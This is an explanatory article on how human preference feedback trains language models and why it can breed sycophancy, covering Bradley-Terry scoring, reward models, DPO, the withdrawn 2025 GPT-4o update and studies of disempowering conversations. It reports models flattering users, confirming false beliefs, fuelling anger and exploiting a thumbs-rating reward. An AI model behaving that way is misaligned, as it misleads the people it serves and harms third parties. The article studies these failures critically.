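# Human feedback for training AI models: what to ask raters beyond which of two answers they prefer

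## How human judgements train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers of chat models like ChatGPT and Claude use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is good. Raters are people whom developers recruit to make these judgements, while users come to the model for their own purposes. A rater usually chooses between two answers to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer that raters chose.

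The method is older than today's chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which was better. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, but a simulated hopping robot learned to do one from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

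### The stages of training

A chat model starts as a neural network that learns, in pre-training, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. This gives it fluency and knowledge of the world, but it only continues the text it is given. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it may add a name and run on into any sentence that could plausibly follow. A chat model replies with a complete answer. In the example from *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF, the answer names George W. Bush and gives his dates in office.

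Supervised fine-tuning causes most of that change. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that the model is usually not trained to imitate the user's messages, so it learns how to respond and not how to ask. In *Training Overview*, he puts the number of examples at about 10,000 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024. Other models wrote most of Tülu 3's examples.

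Preference training comes next and uses raters' choices between answers. Imitation has already taught the model what an acceptable answer looks like, and each comparison adds that one acceptable answer, taken as a whole, is better than another.

Another stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts mathematics problems with known answers, or programming tasks with automatic tests, and a program rewards it when the result is correct. This stage needs no raters, and it contributed much to the "reasoning" models that appeared from 2024 onwards. It cannot directly train a model to give advice about someone's life, because no program can check whether such advice is good.

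This order is a convention, and real recipes don't always follow it. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained at length on checkable problems, then fine-tuned again, and finally trained with a mix of checkable rewards and preference rewards. For several 2026 models, teams first trained separate specialist models and then used all of them to teach a single model. Kimi K3 had nine specialists. In Lambert's account of these recipes, preference training is one of many ingredients, whereas in 2022 it was the main one.

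### From one comparison to a changed model

Suppose a user wants to leave their job and put all their savings into opening a café, and asks the model about the plan. The model produces two answers. Answer A is warm and encouraging. Answer B contains questions about the rent and how many months the reserves would last, and ends with a doubt about the timing. A rater reads both and picks one.

Raters may be able to record more than which answer they prefer. An early Anthropic interface, reproduced in Lambert's *Preference Data*, had an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Training then reduced the eight points to two labels, chosen and rejected. Meta kept the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. So the training software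 normally receives the café comparison as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

To turn winners and losers into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, which can be any number, gives the form in common use:

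P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Chess ratings similarly use the gap in points between two players to predict how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the result. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good in absolute terms, because the rater only preferred it to the other answer on the screen, and both may have been poor.

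If 55 of 100 raters choose answer A, the score gap that fits their votes is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If 90 choose A, it is about 2.20. The gap depends only on how the votes split, so it would be 0.20 whether all 100 raters were close to indifferent or 55 mildly liked A and 45 were alarmed by it.

A reward model learns to produce such scores for any answer. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number instead of text. For each comparison, training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. In the café case, each vote for A raises A's score relative to B's, and each vote for B lowers it. When the scores are equal, every vote has the same size of effect, so the 55 votes for A outweigh the 45 for B. As A's lead grows, votes for A have less effect and votes for B have more,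 until the two sides balance at a gap of 0.20. Real projects rarely pay 100 people to judge one pair, so the score comes from patterns across many similar pairs.

The reward model is useful because it can score answers no rater has read. Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning a separate reward model cut the human effort by a factor of roughly a thousand, which made the method practical.

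Now the chat model itself changes. It receives a fresh batch of prompts and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Left alone, this process would chase the score anywhere. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the full objective is to maximise

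average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities over answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the chat model can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring replies.

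This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. In the café example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. With β at 1, the trained model writes A 55% of the time when choosing between the two, the same rate at which raters chose it. With β at 0.1, the odds become e^(0.20/0.1), about 7.4 to 1, and it writes A 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty still makes the model write the preferred answer much more often than a small majority among raters would suggest.

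Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round, so that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, and the extra term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices in terms of the chat model's own probabilities. Developers can fit that formula to the comparisons directly. Every step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with bigger steps where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. (When the researchers left out that weighting, the model could degenerate.)

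DPO made preference training much easier to attempt. In 2023 many groups outside the big laboratories were struggling to reproduce the full procedure, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, credits DPO with the surge of open models that autumn. Its weakness is that it learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by an earlier or different model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning so that the reward acts on what the model currently writes. Christiano and colleagues met a related problem in 2017. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and endlessly repeated the same volley.

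With a small β, either route leaves the model more encouraging than its raters were. Whether that is a fault depends on the café. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with a narrower version that they can measure: how often a model endorses the user's position on prompts where that position is false. This is inappropriate agreement, a failure to challenge a claim that warrants correction. (Their β is the inverse of the one above, so in their paper a larger value means stronger optimisation.)

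If the rent would use up the café's revenue and the user's savings would last four months, answer A is sycophantic. If the user has run a café before and has a year of reserves, the doubt in answer B may be needless pushback, which is the opposite error. A rater who sees only one short prompt often cannot tell which case applies.

### Why comparisons became the standard

Comparisons became the usual method largely because they are quick and easy to make. The contractors in the 2017 experiments averaged three to five seconds per pair, and Christiano and colleagues found that consistent comparisons were much easier for people to give than consistent absolute scores. Two raters may give the same clip seven and five out of ten, yet agree on which of two clips is better. Training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores in the robot tasks, though neither was consistently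 better in the Atari games.

That is decent evidence about two-second clips of a robot, where raters can see everything that matters, but weaker evidence about advice whose results arrive a year later. The other standard argument is that judging is easier than writing. A rater who could not draft a sensible reply to the would-be café owner may still recognise the better of two. This is plausible, though raters can feel able to judge without judging well. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", and lists written critiques and marks on individual words among the alternatives. These provide more information but cost more to collect, and developers have not used them much.

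### Raters, thumbs and A/B tests

Chat companies draw on at least three sources of feedback, which differ in who judges and what happens to the judgement. People often group these sources together as "user feedback" or "human feedback".

Paid raters make most of the comparisons that the textbook account describes. They follow written instructions and usually work through an outside vendor. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract at around $500,000, with a typical delivery period of six weeks. Companies still use paid raters now that models are much more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs that the company gives to crowd workers. These raters have no personal stake in the situation a prompt describes, but sometimes they wrote the prompt themselves. Lambert asks whether different people should write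 the prompts and judge the answers, since someone who judges replies to their own message may favour the ones that agree with them.

Users give a thumbs up or thumbs down while using the model for their own purposes. Each rating applies to a single answer, without another to compare it to, and carries one bit of information. The would-be café owner who rates answer A is judging a reply about their own plan, on the day they asked. Some algorithms train a model directly on these ratings, and a company can also use them as part of a reward.

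In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new model while the rest keep the old one, and compares how the groups react. The test usually helps people decide whether to release the new model. It does not adjust the model's answers as a reward does, but if a company releases only models its users like, its models will still drift towards those users' preferences over many releases.

Training and evaluation are easy to confuse because the same click can be used for both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests that look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The company had also used thumbs ratings as an extra reward signal when training the GPT-4o update that it withdrew that April. The side-by-side choices that ChatGPT sometimes offers its users look just like a paid rater's task, and an outsider cannot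 tell from the screen whether the answer will train a model or only help to evaluate one. Anyone judging a feedback protocol (the full procedure for collecting judgements) should find out whether each signal is used for training, evaluation or both.

### What else supplies the reward

Human choices are now one of several training signals. OpenAI's 2025 account lists several factors in its rewards: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. Anthropic aims its post-training at the values in a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text directly in training, including to rank responses,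 which is the rater's job in the café example.

Neither company publishes the details, so the mechanics are easier to see in open research. One option is a model judge, which reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. Another is to have the judge apply a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge that writes criteria to suit each pair of answers. The judge scored 90.7 on RewardBench v2, a test of whether a reward system picks the better answer, against 84.1 for the best open reward model of the ordinary single-score kind. Rufus-Air's developers took the cheapest route by downloading an existing reward model. They took their prompts from a public set of human comparisons and ignored the human choices in it.

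Replacing raters in this way does not necessarily remove human judgement, because the judge may have learned its standards from people. The model judges in *RRC* (2026), for instance, learned from about 40,500 comparisons and people's written feedback on them. If those people tended to prefer the encouraging answer, a judge that imitates them well will too. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgements used to train the leading commercial models. Lambert describes the collection of human preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 he knew of no open model whose makers had released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

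## What preference tests measure and what they miss

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Yet the update had done well in the company's tests, including a trial with real users, who liked it.

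### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many smaller changes that teams had tested separately. The April update changed the model's memory of past conversations, the freshness of its data and the use of feedback, including the new reward based on thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

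Adding a second reward can weaken the first one's influence, even if the first is unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores the cautious café answer, B, 0.3 higher than the encouraging answer, A, while the thumbs reward scores A 1.0 higher. If developers add the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.2, B still leads by 0.1. With a weight of 0.4, A leads by 0.1, and training pushes the model towards encouragement. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this reward model was easy for the chat model to exploit. Lambert is inferring this from outside OpenAI, whose own explanation is also tentative.

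The failure of the tests is better documented than its cause. Results from OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk and was researching emotional reliance, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy.

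OpenAI therefore had to weigh good A/B test results against a few testers' unease. It launched the model because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert finds the decision understandable, since researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores and a release like this involves hundreds of them. But the A/B test could not have settled the disagreement, because it measured whether users liked the model, while the testers were worried about the behavior that made users like it.

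The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Roughly 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In it, the company blamed the behavior on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

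The fuller account, published on 2 May, promised changes to release review:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative.
- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and some releases get an extra trial with users who volunteer for it.
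- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it measures success more by whether users leave having done what they came for than by clicks or time spent. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

The promised reforms make it easier for staff to stop a release, but they do not change what a thumbs up or a preference comparison can record.

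### Whether the rater has a preference at all

A rater who has to choose between two answers will choose one even without an opinion. Survey researchers have known this for decades. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random answers. Later work found that offering "I don't know" as an option can shift survey results dramatically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers should look for this problem before they work on better ways to combine raters' judgements.

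A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change when something else does. A rater who notices the words "all my savings" may prefer the cautious café answer, but may prefer the encouraging one on a day when the user's excitement is more striking. Other labels reflect a fault in the task, such as a confusing screen. Even genuine preferences can be about different things, since one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting.

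To see how often raters are inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 did. One PRISM rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

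The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. They classified the cases by their own reading, and a careless click can look just like a non-attitude. They reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so the inconsistency would not average out over enough raters as random inconsistency would. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, though. Someone who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may produce part of the link between consistency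 and higher scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

Both datasets also consist of scores, and Christiano and colleagues had found that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. Their doubts are strongest for questions about values, such as whether to encourage someone who is about to spend their savings.

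Teams collecting feedback can check whether raters are consistent by repeating a small share of items, showing some pairs again in a later session, rewording some prompts, and swapping the order of the two answers. A rater who picks the same answer three times out of four has a weak preference that training can use, whereas a choice that follows the order on the screen has little to do with the answers. These checks will not detect that two raters consistently apply different meanings of "helpful", but interviews about how they read the question can. Screening raters in advance looks less promising, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

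### What a single choice leaves out

Even when a rater firmly prefers one answer, the label doesn't include the reason, and training usually discards the strength of the preference.

Suppose most raters choose the encouraging café answer. They may like its warmth, its optimism about the plan, or its shorter length. Each reason calls for a different change in the model, but this pair cannot show which reasons mattered because the same answer has all three qualities. The reward model also needs training pairs that separate these qualities, such as a warm answer that doubts a plan and a cold one that praises it. With too few such pairs, it can learn to reward optimism when the raters only wanted warmth.

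Giving each answer a single score assumes that preferences are consistent across comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that people choose A over C equal the odds that they choose A over B multiplied by the odds that they choose B over C. If people choose A over B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B over C 70% of the time (2.33 to 1), the model predicts that they choose A over C 78% of the time (3.5 to 1), even if nobody has compared A with C.

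People's choices need not follow that rule. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40, because a different quality stands out in each pair. No set of scores fits those votes. A Bradley-Terry model can represent choices exactly only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of its two numbers. When that is impossible, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training on enough data finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the raters' choices on average. Pairs that appear more often get more weight, so the scores depend partly on which comparisons the developers collected. If the three pairs in this cycle appear equally often, all three answers get the same score and the model predicts an even split for every pair.

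*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures of the rule in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rule follows from R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. A year later Gérard Debreu objected with the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares them on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest.

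Language models also come in families of near-copies. To measure the effect, the researchers multiplied the score gap between two models by a number k:

log-odds that model i beats model j = k × (score of i − score of j)

They set k at 1 for unrelated models, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The k estimated from the votes was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models. About 136,000 votes on newer models showed the same pattern, with more uncertainty.

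The assumption fails, but not by much. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Arena voters also see only two answers at a time, so their votes can test the multiplication rule but not Luce's full axiom. To test the full axiom, Bakshi and colleagues gave language-model judges three answers at once. Across all prompts combined, a near-copy took its votes mostly from its twin, as expected from Debreu's objection. Within single prompts, the effect was weaker and was clear for only two of the four judges.

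Nobody yet knows whether reward models have the same problem. They might, because their training data often pairs two answers from one model, and these are near-copies too. But Arena scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, and Bakshi and colleagues offer the connection only as a hypothesis. The case is firmer for comparing a new version directly with the old one when a company wants to know which is better. In their simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within three points, while votes against other models left an error of 2.5 points, however many were collected.

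Better statistics would not have saved the GPT-4o update, though. A more precise comparison would have shown, more precisely, that users liked it.

### Judging before the consequences

A rater choosing between two answers has not yet seen the results of acting on either one. They can read both café answers in a minute, but the rent may only become a problem in the fourth month. Even a stable preference, recorded with its strength and reasons, doesn't measure those results.

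In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) use the term alignment myopia for focusing narrowly on immediate preferences and giving too little attention to later consequences. They review studies of AI's effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of agency. In each area, they find benefits that users feel during the conversation, when ratings can capture them, and possible harms that appear later. In one year-long study of cancer specialists, early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A specialist who praised the tool in the first month could have been right that it saved time without yet seeing that loss.

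Part of this argument needs no experiment, since a judgement made before the outcome cannot take the outcome into account. But Denton and colleagues do not establish how often such judgements conflict with outcomes. They ran no new experiment, and the studies they collect mostly concern the effects of using AI, however it was trained. They accept that preference training is not the only cause of the harms they describe. Some lasting effects are good. People who practise a difficult conversation with a chatbot can feel more confident in the real one, and AI companions may improve the wellbeing of people who already have a reasonable social network.

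Later outcomes matter, but developers don't train on them because of the credit-assignment problem, according to Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. Regret, or progress towards a goal, shows up days or weeks after a conversation, if anyone records it at all, and it is hard to tell which of many answers contributed. Training therefore relies on immediate signals such as a thumbs up. Denton and colleagues add that diary studies and panels, the usual methods for following people over time, are hard to run at scale. Participants' jobs, families and other circumstances also affect how their lives go.

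Measuring over a longer period doesn't necessarily give a better measure. Early recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media platforms, were optimised for clicks and views. Denton and colleagues recount that companies later realised clicks often diverge from users' longer-term interests and turned to "long-term value". In practice this mostly meant keeping people on the platform, which can make compulsive use worse. OpenAI's interest in return visits raises the same doubt, because people return to tools they have come to depend on as well as tools that help them. Its promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction doesn't fully solve the problem, since a user can be satisfied for months with a model that keeps agreeing with them.

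### Harm across a conversation, and people who have no vote

Raters usually judge one answer at a time, so they can miss harm that only becomes visible over many answers. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking about ambiguous signals from someone they like. Telling the user once that the other person is probably just busy may be sensible, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation. A rater who sees only one of these replies would have no reason to mark it down.

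Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. Claude models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' classifications were within one step of a person's on a four-step scale. That is a fairly loose standard, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

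Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which employed two of the researchers, puts them at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Personal topics were much riskier. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

The false beliefs usually began with a suspicion or a grand idea that the user brought. Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation, sometimes over dozens of exchanges. In other conversations, Claude wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. Most users had asked for this kind of help.

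Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

When the text suggested that harm had actually occurred, approval was well below average for actions and value judgements. This drop is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify those cases. Approval remained above average among people who had adopted false beliefs. This result is more worrying for anyone designing a feedback protocol, because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to click thumbs down, and asking them again a month later may not help.

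The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. Users decide whether to leave one, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them. The data is therefore stronger evidence that thumbs ratings fail to flag these conversations than that users prefer disempowering answers to the alternatives.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, or reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude generate 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from increasingly large groups of these samples. The share of disempowering answers among the picks barely changed as the groups grew. It would have risen if the model favoured such answers and fallen if it scored them lower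 than others.

This result is better than the thumbs data suggested, and it counts against the idea that preference training inevitably pushes models towards disempowering people. It also means the preference model did little to prevent the problem. However, the test was artificial and its grader was noisy. The grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase like "but you know best".

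The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could see harm grow within a long conversation but not across weeks of use. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who leaves ratings could explain the increase. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards operate mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

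Many of these conversations also affect someone who isn't taking part. Potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings. In some conversations Claude called a user's partner narcissistic or abusive, presumably after hearing only one side. Neither that partner nor the would-be café owner's spouse, who may own half the savings, can rate the answer. Anderson and colleagues observe that nearly all the measures companies optimise concern the individual user, while effects on everyone else are checked in a later audit, if at all. A paid rater could consider the spouse, but the question "which answer is better?" doesn't direct them to.

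### Where immediate preference is a good target

These limits matter far less for much of what people do with chat models, because the consequences appear soon enough to inform the rating. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, and someone who asked for a document can usually tell at once whether it is the right one. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, and less than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

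Anderson and colleagues want companies to train models for long-term wellbeing, but they consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding, summaries and retrieval. They propose an optional wellbeing mode and would leave the default in place. Summaries seem to be their weakest example, because a reader who hasn't seen the original can't tell what is missing.

There is also a case for using immediate preferences in personal advice, because they at least belong to the people who express them. Someone else may have to decide what counts as a user's wellbeing, and a model trained on that decision could become intrusive or moralising. Denton and colleagues take this risk seriously and do not want to replace users' preferences with one fixed conception of welfare, since ideas of a good life differ between people and cultures. If the would-be café owner has thought about the risk and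 only wants help with the lease, a lecture on savings is needless pushback.

Lambert suggests that the withdrawn GPT-4o may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. He has no data for this, but it would help explain the good test results. An average over all conversations can hide a problem in the small share that concern people's lives, especially when the users in those conversations are also pleased. A company could at least report A/B test results separately for personal advice and have someone read a sample of those conversations.

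Thumbs ratings are still useful for finding faults. Even in its account of what went wrong, OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means a real problem. Lambert also sees it as an understandable sign of frustration, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs up. A thumbs down is therefore a good reason to read the answer, while a thumbs up for personal advice is weak evidence that the advice was good. A thumbs down still needs interpretation, since the would-be café owner might give one to answer B for getting the rent wrong or for giving a correct figure they didn't want to hear.

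## How much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference labels

How much a team can reduce a model's sycophancy by changing what it asks raters depends on how much of that sycophancy comes from the raters' choices. Studies from 2026 disagree about this. One shows mathematically how preference training amplifies a bias towards agreement in the reward. Another measured open models at every stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy was present before preference training began.

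### How training magnifies a small tilt

Shapira and colleagues found that training against a reward makes a behaviour more common when the starting model's answers that show the behaviour tend to earn higher rewards than its other answers.

Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's position and 0 for one that does not. Let r be the answer's reward, and let s be the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the penalty weight β in the training objective. Then, for any one prompt:

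share endorsing after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(s·r)) / average of e^(s·r)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. The average is always positive, so only the covariance determines whether the share of endorsing answers rises or falls. The formula follows from the exact solution to the training objective, which multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(s·r) and rescales. The new share of endorsing answers is therefore the average of g·e^(s·r) divided by the average of e^(s·r). Subtracting the old share, which is the average of g, gives the covariance of g and e^(s·r) divided by the average of e^(s·r).

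In the café example, 55 of 100 raters chose the encouraging answer, A, so it scored 0.20 higher than the cautious answer, B. If the starting model writes each equally often and B's score is set at zero, the trained model writes A 55% of the time at strength 1, as before. At strength 5, A's weight, e^(s·r), is e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7, while B's is 1, so the model writes A 73% of the time. The covariance formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (2.7 − 1), or about 0.43, and dividing it by the average weight, 1.85, gives a rise of 23 percentage points from the starting 50%.

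The covariance also depends on the starting share, p. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, it includes the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the model almost always or almost never behaves that way. If the starting model encouraged only 2% of such plans, the same tilt at strength 5 would raise that to about 5%.

At low training strength, a team can predict whether training will raise or lower agreement by comparing the average reward of agreeing answers with that of correcting ones. At high strength, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees half the time before training. Every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Training at strength 1 raises agreement to 58%, but training at strength 2 cuts it to 26%, because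 the high-scoring corrections become most of the model's answers. Rare agreeing answers with very high scores could instead raise agreement.

The theory also describes how raters' choices shape the learned reward. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can bias the reward toward agreement or correction, and the direction depends on the average log-odds, across those pairs, that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 to 40 in nine tenths of the pairs and the correcting answer 99 to 1 in the rest. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction on average. This part of the argument assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices roughly fit the Bradley-Terry model.

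To see how often real reward models have such a tilt, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistake. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user objects to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three small open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

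Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest, as the theory predicts. A fine-tuned model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and the theorem does not imply that preference training raises sycophancy overall. The overall effect depends on how large the tilts are in each direction. Some of the measured tilt may also be about style, because the instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more confident answers, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Their questions also had correct answers, so the results are a limited guide to advice about a café.

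### Sycophancy at each stage of training

A more direct test is to measure the same model's sycophancy before and after preference training. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most developers release only the finished model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) whose developers had published the intermediate versions: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

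Three tests measured the models' sycophancy. In the pushback test, a user argues for a wrong answer to a mathematical or medical question that the model can answer correctly, sometimes citing an invented source. The test measures how often the model then gives a wrong answer. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask which side the model supports. A score of 50% is neutral. The social test uses requests for advice and other personal statements, including Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. It measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

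| Test | Model | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
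| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

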